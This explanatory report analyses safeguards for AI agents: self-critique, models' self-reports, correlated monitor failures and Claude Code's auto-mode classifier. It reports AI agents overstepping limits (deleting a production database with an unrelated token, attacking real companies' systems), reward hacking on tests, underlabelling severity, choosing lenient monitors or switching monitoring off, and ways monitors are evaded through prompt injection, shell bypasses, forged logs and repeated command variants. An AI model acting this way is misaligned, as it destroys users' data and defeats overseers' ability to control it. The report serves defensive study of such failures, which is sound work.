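In a later assessment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the session. The copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The agent in the incident had more information than the copies but judged worse, so access to the full context, usually an advantage of self-critique, can also mislead the model.

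A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, did stop its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran the session from various points, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. One successful stop is weak evidence that a safeguard is reliable if its success depends on chance. Salem's breakers also opened correctly two days before they failed.

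### When the stop depends on the model's verdict

An automatic stop would have prevented the model from overruling its own flag in many of these cases. That protection would depend on how accurately the model rates its own actions.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own. In the baseline, the model rated a piece of code or a proposed action that appeared in the user's message in a fresh conversation. In the other conditions, the same code or action appeared in the model's own previous turn, or the model produced and rated it in a single reply. The experiments covered ten models and included coding, email and general computer use.

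In one experiment, models rated the correctness of code patches, which the researchers could check by running the software's own tests. They measured the ratings' accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its previous turn, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply. The chance that a broken patch outranks a working one rose from 1% to 11%.

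The bias also affected judgements of safety. In one setting, the researchers used prompt injection, planting instructions in the code that induced the model to write insecure patches. Self-attribution made the model five times more likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the disclosure was its own action. Extreme shifts towards greater caution were five to ten times less common.

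Self-attribution could make an automatic stop much less effective. Suppose a fresh reviewer wrongly approves 5% of insecure patches and the software reliably blocks the rest. If self-attribution makes wrong approvals five times as common, 25% of insecure patches get through, and the risk reduction factor falls from 20 to 4 even though the blocking mechanism still works.

More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling the model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch also had little effect, usually changing its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias depended on where the action appeared in the conversation, so moving the action into a new conversation largely removes the bias. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, because the provider cannot reuse what it has already computed for the session.

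Developers can easily miss this bias. When models rated code from a different source that was presented as their own, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A team that tests its self-monitor on a fixed set of examples may therefore greatly overestimate how well it will work in deployment. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple exchanges, so the size of the bias in sessions that last for hours is unknown. A reviewer in a fresh conversation can still make mistakes that come from its training, and even different models share some of those mistakes.

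### Reports that the model chooses to send

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether models would report their own misbehaviour. They gave four reasoning models tools for opening a channel to an AI or human monitor. To open one, the model had to name its misbehaviour, quote the evidence and rate the severity.

The tasks tempted models to misbehave by adopting an answer that the prompt hinted at, using an answer that appeared to have leaked, or tailoring advice to a demographic attribute such as the user's age. Each type of misbehavior had 50 cases. GPT-5, acting as an external judge, read the full sessions and decided which warranted a report.

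When the tools were optional, the models filed on average about 16% as many reports as there were warranted cases. Requiring at least one tool call raised the figure to about 87%, and tying the model's evaluation to a call raised it to about 147%. The last figure exceeds 100% because models also filed reports when the judge had found nothing wrong. A developer who connected such reports to an automatic stop would halt many harmless sessions.

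Across all conditions in the study, models reported 478 cases of misbehaviour that the judge rated medium or high severity, but they labelled 474 of these low and none high. The claim in the study's summary that models never reported high-severity misbehaviour is therefore true only of the labels the models chose. For staff who read the most severe reports first, the effect could be much the same as no report, because nearly all the serious cases would be at the bottom of the queue. The result does not show how the models would report a catastrophe, because "high" in this study means that the misbehaviour materially shaped the model's answer, which is far less harmful than deleting a database.

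The models' choice of monitor is another concern. In one version of the experiment, the models could report to an AI monitor or to a junior, senior or lead human reviewer. The tool descriptions differed only in the monitor's name, yet the models mostly chose the AI monitor or the junior reviewer and almost never the lead. The models could also switch monitoring off. When the researchers made the first tool calls fail, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 47% of runs with two monitors, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost never did.

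All four models have publicly available weights. Other models may report more readily, as the Claude models did in Ozer and Nti's experiment. Even a truthful report does not stop the action it describes. In that experiment, Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes, but it had still submitted the wrong code. Across the five models that cheated, the judges found a clear explanation in only 30% of cheating episodes.

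Training can make models much more honest about themselves. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a factual question, correctly or incorrectly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. They then gave it longer tasks with a hidden objective, such as secretly sharing a user's location with an outside email address, and told it to keep the objective confidential. After each task, they asked the model whether it had been pursuing a hidden objective.

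Before the training, the model consistently denied having hidden objectives when questioned. Afterwards, the questioning's F1 score, which penalises both missed objectives and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0 to 0.98. This is remarkable because the model had been trained only to admit factual errors, yet it also admitted hidden objectives in tasks of 20 to 150 turns. But it still carried out those objectives about as often as before. An investigator would learn that the agent had shared the location only after the outsider had received it.

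The experiment's hidden objectives came from the prompt, and a model might be less able to describe an objective it acquired during training. The experiment's training also made the model less obedient in general. When the developer's instructions conflicted with the user's, it followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the new honesty may therefore come from the model being less inclined to obey the order to keep quiet.

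### A confession after nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem. It decided to fix this by deleting some stored data, and it used an access token from an unrelated file to send one command to the cloud provider Railway. The command deleted the live database's storage and the backups that Railway kept with it. The deletion took nine seconds. Farrant (2026) notes in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that no human had approved it.

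Crane said that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it admitted that it had guessed instead of verifying, run a destructive action without being asked, and not understood the action beforehand.

This confession was in many respects an accurate review of the command. If the model had written it before sending the command, and a program had blocked any command the model condemned, the database would have survived. But Crane asked only after the model had deleted the database and customers had lost reservations.

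The confession is also an unreliable account of the cause. A model composes its explanation from the conversation, which by then includes evidence of the disaster and a question from an unhappy user. Live Science points out that agents can be sycophantic, tending to say what the user wants to hear. The agent's words therefore don't establish whether it considered the rules and dismissed them or never considered them at all. This difference matters to an engineer because an automatic stop based on self-critique would help only if the model had raised an objection in time.

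A company can still use an explanation to change its permissions and make another deletion less likely. PocketOS depended on Railway to recover its data. Railway told Live Science that it had restored the data and that it keeps both user and disaster backups.

### Giving the model a way to stop

A model that tries to stop also needs a way to end the task. Anthropic's later assessment describes a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems "after being unable to abort its task". Anthropic had not yet investigated this incident as closely as the others, but the incident suggests that having no way to end a task can contribute to harm.

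In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the option to quit a task. Quitting ended the task immediately. The 144 simulated tasks involved tools such as bank accounts and smart locks, and the user's instructions left out important details. Offering the option raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling agents that they must quit if, for example, they could not rule out negative consequences raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

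Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose most, from 1.0 to 2.2, because it quit 72% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the same instructions, and its score fell slightly. Both models had the same option to quit, so the difference came from how readily they used it.

The small loss of helpfulness is less reassuring than it looks, because the tasks were risky by design and the models averaged only about 1.0 out of 3 for helpfulness without the option to quit, so the score had little room to fall. Users would soon abandon an agent that quit 72% of routine office work. Another language model simulated the tools and scored the results, which adds uncertainty.

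Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a narrow authority to halt, which lets these two models end a conversation with a persistently abusive user in Anthropic's consumer chat products. Claude may do so only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks for it. Anthropic directs Claude not to do this if someone may be at imminent risk of harm. Once Claude ends a conversation, the user cannot overrule the decision or send new messages in that conversation.

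The user can, however, immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so the feature does little to stop a determined user. Anthropic developed it mainly as a precaution in case its models have welfare that abuse could harm, and letting a model leave one conversation may be enough for that purpose.

The hazard in this case begins with the user's behaviour, so the model has some independence that it lacks when reviewing its own commands, although the user's messages can still influence its judgement. The feature would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent there needed to stop itself but did not identify any reason to do so.

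### The best case, and its place in the formula

Self-critique can draw on what a model knows about its own aims, whereas an outside monitor has to infer them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, an AI monitor that read the transcripts detected almost none of the hidden objectives, while questioning the trained model revealed nearly all of them. Self-critique also uses few resources. Most importantly, it can reduce the number of dangerous actions an agent attempts.

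Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, measured such a reduction. Eight models worked on nine programming problems whose automatic checkers were faulty, so honest work could fail. Gomez gave some agents a tool for reporting defects, some a written policy against cheating, and some both. Each condition had 360 runs.

| Condition | Runs with cheating |
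|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One added sentence against cheating | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Written policy only | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating altogether, and Gomez detected no drop in the number of problems solved and no extra cost. Only 2 of the 154 runs with a report also included cheating. The reports identified the real defect in 153 cases. In the conditions with a reporting tool, they revealed defects in 73 runs where a monitor of the agents' visible reasoning had missed them.

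A reporting tool does not help every model. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with the tool alone than with neither measure, and two Gemini models accounted for all the cheating that remained when agents had both. Gomez also told agents that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests", so part of the tool's effect may come from that advice. Nine problems from one benchmark are also a narrow basis for predicting how agents will behave in other work. For example, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they looked for workarounds instead of reporting broken tasks.

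Still, the two measures together cut cheating to less than a quarter of its original rate. If self-critique, which takes only a few lines of text, did as much for the agent in the earlier example, its attempted destructive deletions would fall from 12 a year to about 3. With the same blocking monitor and backups, expected losses would fall from 0.06 to 0.015 a year. With a monitor that only logs, they would fall from 0.6 to 0.15 a year, or about one loss every seven years.

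This calculation treats the benefit of self-critique as fewer initiating events, because by the time the model issues a bad command, self-critique has already failed or the model has ignored it. Counting self-critique as a layer too would count the same benefit twice. If the company recorded its 12 attempts while self-critique was running, the expected loss with the blocking monitor is 0.06 a year. An analyst who also counted self-critique as a layer with a 25% failure rate would report 0.015 a year, a quarter of the correct figure.

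Self-critique can also change the kind of attempts that reach the monitor. Suppose that 9 of the original 12 deletions are obvious mistakes, of which the monitor misses 5%, and the other 3 are subtle, of which it misses 25%. Overall it misses 1.2 of 12, or 10%. If self-critique removes the nine obvious mistakes, the monitor misses 25% of what remains, and the company can expect 0.0375 losses a year instead of the 0.015 that the old 10% rate would predict. Attempts have fallen by 75%, but losses have fallen by less than 40%. To estimate losses correctly, the company has to measure the monitor's failure rate on commands that the agent has already reviewed and decided to send.

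## Separate monitors that share weaknesses with the model

A company that doesn't trust self-critique can have a second model review the agent's commands. The second model works in its own conversation, which largely removes the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured. It can still miss the same dangerous commands as the agent, because the two models may have learned from the same text, read the same misleading file or run under the same account. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two or more safeguards together, as wear and neglect did to Salem's two breakers.

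### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose two blocking monitors guard a database, and each misses 10% of destructive deletions. If their failures are independent, both miss the same deletion 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. Engineers correct this estimate with the beta factor, which Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes as the standard treatment of common-cause failure. The beta factor β is the fraction of one safeguard's failures whose cause also defeats the other. If each monitor misses a fraction p of the deletions, then approximately:

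joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers deletions that both monitors miss for the same reason, and the second covers deletions that they miss for unrelated reasons. If 30% of failures are shared, both monitors miss 0.03 + 0.07² = 3.5% of deletions. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, with 12 attempted deletions a year and backups that fail 5% of the time.

| Shared fraction of failures | Both monitors miss | Risk reduction factor | Permanent data losses a year |
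|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 100 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 1.8% | 55 | 0.011 |
| 30% | 3.5% | 29 | 0.021 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 19 | 0.032 |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 0.060 |

A third monitor with the same weakness would hardly help. With a shared fraction of 30%, it would lower the joint miss rate only from 3.5% to 0.03 + 0.07³ = 3.03%, and no number of further monitors could bring the rate below 3%. Cutting the shared fraction to 10% would lower the rate more, even with only two monitors.

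Sharing a weakness with the agent is even worse, as when one flow meter feeds both a heater's control system and its safety system. Suppose a monitor normally misses 10% of destructive deletions, but whatever misled the agent also misleads the monitor in 30% of the agent's destructive deletions. The monitor then misses 37% of them (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10), and its risk reduction factor drops from 10 to less than 3.

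### Five things a monitor can share with the agent

A monitor resembles the agent most closely when the two share training data and weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. If the agent wrongly classifies a command as harmless, a monitor that is a copy of the same model with different instructions will probably do the same. A model from another company has different weights but may have learned from much of the same public text. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several models certify changes to computer infrastructure, therefore treats the correlation between models of one family as potentially high unless test data justify a lower estimate, and expects some correlation even between families. Switching vendors also means paying a second supplier and showing it confidential records, and training a model on different data would cost far more. Human reviewers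 are slow and expensive, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that their errors should overlap less with a model's because people learn by a different process from different data.

Two models with nothing else in common can fail together if they read the same false information. An agent might describe a storage volume as test data when it holds the live database. A monitor that sees only this description cannot discover the mistake, but one that queries the cloud provider can. The developer has to build and maintain that connection, and each query adds delay. Developers can also withhold the agent's text from the monitor, as Anthropic does with Claude Code's classifier, but the monitor then loses context that might distinguish routine cleanup from a disaster. In one of Yang's experiments, adding a human-written description of each action cut a DeepSeek model's misses from 5 of 87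 to none and its false alarms from 22% to 9%. Many of those descriptions named the threat, so the improvement mostly shows how strongly accompanying text can affect a verdict. A misleading description from the agent could make verdicts less accurate.

If a developer trained both a model and its monitor to finish tasks and satisfy users, the model may take a risky shortcut to get the work done and the monitor may allow it. The developer could instead train the monitor only to recognise harm. That requires a large set of labelled actions, and a monitor that isn't rewarded for finished tasks may cause more false stops.

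The computer a software agent runs on and the permissions it holds are often its weakest points. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems and tests Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. By default, such agents act with the full authority of the user who runs them. In the tests, access checks were built into individual tools, so an agent could write a file through the command shell after the file tool had blocked the write. Agents also write their own audit logs, and all three products accepted a forged record as a genuine user message when they resumed a session. If the monitor runs under the same account as the agent, a mistaken command could end the monitor's process or overwrite its settings. Giving the monitor its own machine, account and credentials prevents this, but it requires more infrastructure and delays every check. The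 developer must also decide whether the agent stops or continues unmonitored when the monitor is unreachable.

Finally, the same people may configure both the model and its monitor. In the Anthropic evaluations that let Claude attack real companies, the instructions wrongly said that there was no internet access. The same staff would probably have told a monitor the same thing. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that critical systems need checking that is technically and organisationally independent of development, to a degree that depends on what is at stake. It attributes modern aircraft accidents to mistakes in the requirements, rather than in checking that the system met them. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had properly dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. A second monitor built to the same mistaken requirements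 would approve the same actions. Avoiding this takes a second team with the standing to disagree with the first. This slows every change, and a company the size of PocketOS may not be able to afford a second team.

### How often language models err together

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Agreement alone is a poor guide, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Their metric, CAPA, removes the agreement expected from accuracy:

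CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a score of 1 means they always agree. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. The more capable models had higher scores, which means their mistakes were more alike. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty did not explain the trend.

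They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84, and a weaker relationship remained after controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A monitor with this bias is most likely to approve the mistakes of an agent that resembles it.

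Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, which was how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% expected from random guesses. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, against 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, on Hugging Face, for architecture. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

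A monitor that can only allow or block has one way to miss a dangerous action, so the value of a second monitor depends on how often both miss the same one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often models erred together when choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper calculates how many independent judges a group is equivalent to as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. By this formula, the three leading models were worth 1.4 independent judges. Five small open models, each used with two prompts, were worth 3.5, but they were right only 63% of the time. The leading models'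 errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small models, so using models of different ability reduced shared errors far more than using models from different companies.

Other studies find similar overlap in different tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Studies disagree on whether using models from different families reduces the overlap. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that the errors of image-reading models had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models making rough numerical estimates, with no distinguishable effect of family.

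The effect of the training objective is also unsettled. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with the same reinforcement-learning method, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

These experiments used exam questions, forecasts and preferences, whereas Yang tested monitors on proposed agent actions, including 560 that they should have blocked. Anthropic's Haiku and Opus models each missed 10.5% of those. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, giving a beta factor of about 46%. Combining models from different vendors barely helped, as GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model together gave about as much protection as 1.3 independent monitors, no more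 than a pair of Claude models.

Yang also tested a different kind of monitor, a set of 174 rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns, and it did much better. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions on their own, and 1.3% got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. But a monitor with independent errors can still miss too much to be useful. On a set of actions involving cloud services and access credentials, which the rules were not designed for, they missed 53%, so they caught only about half of the dangerous actions that a partner let through. On shell scripts from another research team, the overlap between the rules' misses and the models' was about midway between independence and complete dependence. Yang did not test an attacker who adapts to the monitors, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none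 of them matches.

### Why the shared fraction is hard to estimate

Even monitors without a common blind spot can miss the same actions, because some actions are hard for every monitor to judge. Suppose half of all dangerous actions are easy to judge and half are hard, and each of two monitors misses 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones. Each monitor then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent on every individual action, 1.8% of dangerous actions get past both monitors, rather than the 1% that multiplying their overall miss rates would predict, because the misses are concentrated in the hard half.

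The distinction affects which safeguard a company should choose. If two models share a flaw from training, a model without that flaw should help. If the commands are too obscure for any model, another model will add little, and the company needs a fixed rule or tighter permissions. Yang tried to separate the two explanations and attributed between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how difficulty and misses were defined. The rest may not all come from a shared flaw, because the measure of difficulty was imperfect.

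Pairwise correlations between monitors' errors do not determine how often three or more monitors miss the same unsafe action. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of unsafe actions, and each pair misses 1% together, as it would if their errors were independent. All three could still miss together between 0% and 1% of the time, whereas independence predicts 0.1%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a general proof of this limitation and recommends measuring shared errors on outputs the watched system can produce, rather than assuming that monitors are independent because their models have different names or providers.

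When monitors work well, tests produce few joint misses, which makes the joint miss rate hard to estimate precisely. The 1.3% rate for the rules and Opus is based on seven cases out of 560, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Miss rates also depend on scoring. GPT-5.5 often asked for human review instead of giving a verdict. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if such a request counted as a catch, but 9.8% if only a block counted. The 9.8% figure is the relevant one for a company with nobody available to review requests.

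A company could carefully measure its beta factor on one model and then run another without noticing, which would make the estimate out of date. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the provider's service answered 50 of 112 batches with the older Opus 4.8. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was a field that recorded which model had answered.

### When safety training shares the same gaps

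The same question arises for the methods developers use to make models safe in the first place. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026), a paper at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, examines defence in depth, the use of several protections so that safety survives the failure of some. As with monitors, the benefit shrinks if the protections fail under the same conditions.

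Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three techniques are cheap and fit current practice: training a model on people's ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, which include a model that learns early to feign good behaviour and training that generalises in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the training process that all three rely on. Techniques with fewer of these weaknesses tend to have a high "safety tax", meaning they cost more or produce less capable systems. One example is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

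The paper does not cover monitors, but its argument also applies to them. Most monitors based on language models come from the same training process as the agents they watch, so they may have the same five weaknesses, and the easiest monitor to add is often the least independent.

This analysis is theoretical, and its yes-or-no entries do not show how likely each condition is. Two techniques that share only a very rare condition would still be nearly independent. Some entries are also debatable. The summary table lists a method called iterated amplification as safe from deception and from collusion between AI systems, but according to the text it may be prone to both. The overlap among the three common techniques is better supported, because it follows from how developers apply them.

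### The reference monitor

Computer security has long had a standard for mechanisms that must control untrusted programs. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) assumed that a malicious user would write programs to seize control of the machine, and warned that adding security to an existing system would not stop such a user. This study is associated with the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. The monitor must meet three conditions, which *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) restates for AI agents that handle money: nothing can bypass it, it resists tampering, and it is small or structured enough for someone to evaluate.

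A language model used as a monitor can meet the condition that the monitor always runs, but only if the surrounding software ensures it. For example, if the database accepts commands only through a gateway that calls the monitor first, the agent can't send a command without the monitor running. The coding agents that allowed actions through the shell after their file tool had refused them fail this condition, however good the file tool's check is.

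A monitor can be made only partly resistant to tampering. Running it under a separate account can protect its weights and instructions from the agent, but the monitor still has to read commands that the agent wrote. In their tests of coding agents, Li and colleagues found that a model-based permission monitor received text that the agent controlled, so the agent could influence a verdict without altering the monitor. Safety rules written into the agent's own prompt meet none of the three conditions.

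Current language models have billions of weights, too many for anyone to verify by inspection what a model will do with every possible command, so developers rely on tests. Anderson saw the limits of testing in the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers of the period. If a team had failed to break in, that would have shown only that the system's security was unknown, and every known team had succeeded. Large numbers of automated tests can at least be used to estimate how often attacks of the same kind would succeed.

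A short program can meet all three conditions if its task is simple enough, such as refusing every delete command that the agent's account sends to a production database. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar arrangement, in which a thoroughly checked "guard" compensates for a component that engineers cannot fully verify. The program enforces fixed limits. The language model reviews the actions the program allows and can only add refusals, so its mistakes cannot let through anything the program forbids. The drawback is that the program also blocks some legitimate deletions, which the company must give up or approve another way.

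### The case for the strongest monitor

Many developers would still prefer the most capable model available, even if it closely resembles the agent. A monitor has to understand what it is judging, and recognising that one line of a long script destroys a backup can take as much skill as writing the script. A weaker model may have different blind spots, but also more of them. Suppose a strong monitor misses 3% of dangerous actions in general but 8% of those from an agent it resembles, while a weaker, unrelated monitor misses 12% in both cases. The strong monitor is still the better choice, even though resembling the agent nearly triples its miss rate.

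Evidence from two studies supports this view. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, although their errors were the most strongly correlated of any group. Combining six leading models with five small ones gave nearly three times as much independent evidence but only 91.5% accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

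Majority voting is a poor model of blocking, however, because a company can let any one monitor veto an action. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. With a veto, a monitor that is usually worse than the best one can still catch something the best one misses, though every monitor with a veto also adds its own false stops.

Greater general ability does not guarantee a better monitor either. On a set of safety-related comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found that the mixed group scored 71.3% and the three leading models 68.0%. In Yang's tests, the small Haiku model missed as many dangerous actions as the larger Opus. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 under somewhat different test conditions. The older model also flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for the newer one, so it missed fewer dangerous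 actions partly because it flagged actions more readily.

A company that can run only one monitor should therefore test the candidates on dangerous actions from its own agent, with each set to a rate of false stops the company can tolerate. The resulting miss rate already includes the effect of any resemblance between the monitor and the agent. A second monitor should be judged by how many actions it stops that the first one missed. Yang measured this by taking each trio from four language models and adding either the fourth model or the rules. When only outright blocks counted, the fourth model stopped 22 actions that the trios had missed, and the rules stopped 86.

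## Classifiers that block an action before it happens

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now have a classifier that judges risky commands before they run and can block them. The setting is called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. In both, the classifier replaces a person who would otherwise have to approve those commands. Both companies have published figures on how often their classifier fails, so readers can estimate how much protection it gives.

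### One command through auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains the design as of March 2026, describes a case from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and they can be stored on the user's own machine or on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

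In auto mode, Claude Code would first check this command against fixed rules. It always allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and users can add rules that allow other commands. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one that allows every Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Claude Code also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review, since the user can inspect those changes later in the version history. The delete command matches no rule and isn't a file edit, so it goes to the classifier.

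The classifier is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion and sending internal data to outsiders. It first acts as a quick filter and gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Commands that pass the filter run. If the filter blocks a command, the same model rereads the material and reasons step by step before deciding, to clear false alarms. In the branch example, this second stage should confirm the block because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

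The agent then receives the denial with a reason, and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user which ones to remove. A false stop therefore usually means one retry rather than the end of the session. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again.

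In HSE's terms, each denial works as an interlock and the limit on denials works as a trip. The March design also had a trip for unattended runs, in which nobody is present to answer a prompt. When such a run reached the limit, Claude Code ended the agent's process. An unattended agent that reaches the limit now keeps working without the blocked action, according to Anthropic's current product documentation, *Permission modes*, so these runs still have the interlock but no longer have this trip.

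That matters if an agent keeps submitting different versions of a forbidden command. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of dangerous commands, as it did in one of Anthropic's tests. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%, within three attempts and 84% within ten. The true figures are probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one version tends to block similar ones. Still, a limit on attempts gives protection that a better classifier alone would not.

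Claude Code also denies an action if the classifier returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex's reviewer also refuses by default if it times out or produces a malformed answer. An outage then stops work instead of removing the protection. Salem's undervoltage attachment followed the same principle, since it was meant to open the breaker whenever it lost voltage.

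### What the classifier reads, and what it misses as a result

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, such as the commands it tries to run. Anthropic has Claude Code remove the agent's own comments because an agent could use them to persuade the classifier to approve a bad command, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. Claude Code also removes the output of the agent's tools, because files and web pages can contain planted instructions. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an unfamiliar web address, the classifier does not receive the file's contents, but it can still detect that the user did not ask for this.

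Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted when it also read the agent's comments and the tool output. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The restriction leaves the classifier without information it sometimes needs. If an agent cancels a computing job called "abc123" that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. The text of a command also doesn't always show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that cleans up a project and rebuilds it. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and source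 code in another.

Wu and colleagues tested this weakness with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool also deletes or overwrites a protected file. They ran auto mode with other companies' models as the agent and the classifier, and 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. They then replaced the built-in classifier with their own system, Caper, which used the same reviewing model. Caper saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command with the network disconnected, and shows the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot. With Caper, the share of tasks ending in harm fell to 6.9%, and on a broader benchmark of 682 tasks it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

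In Caper, the reviewer did better with a report of the command's effects than with the full conversation. When it read only the command, 44.1% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 52.0% of harmless counterparts that used the same command. Reading the full conversation reduced harm to 17.6% but raised false blocks to 61.8%. With only the command and the report, harm was 1.0% and there were no false blocks. These results support Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's comments, but suggest that the classifier needs more facts about the workspace.

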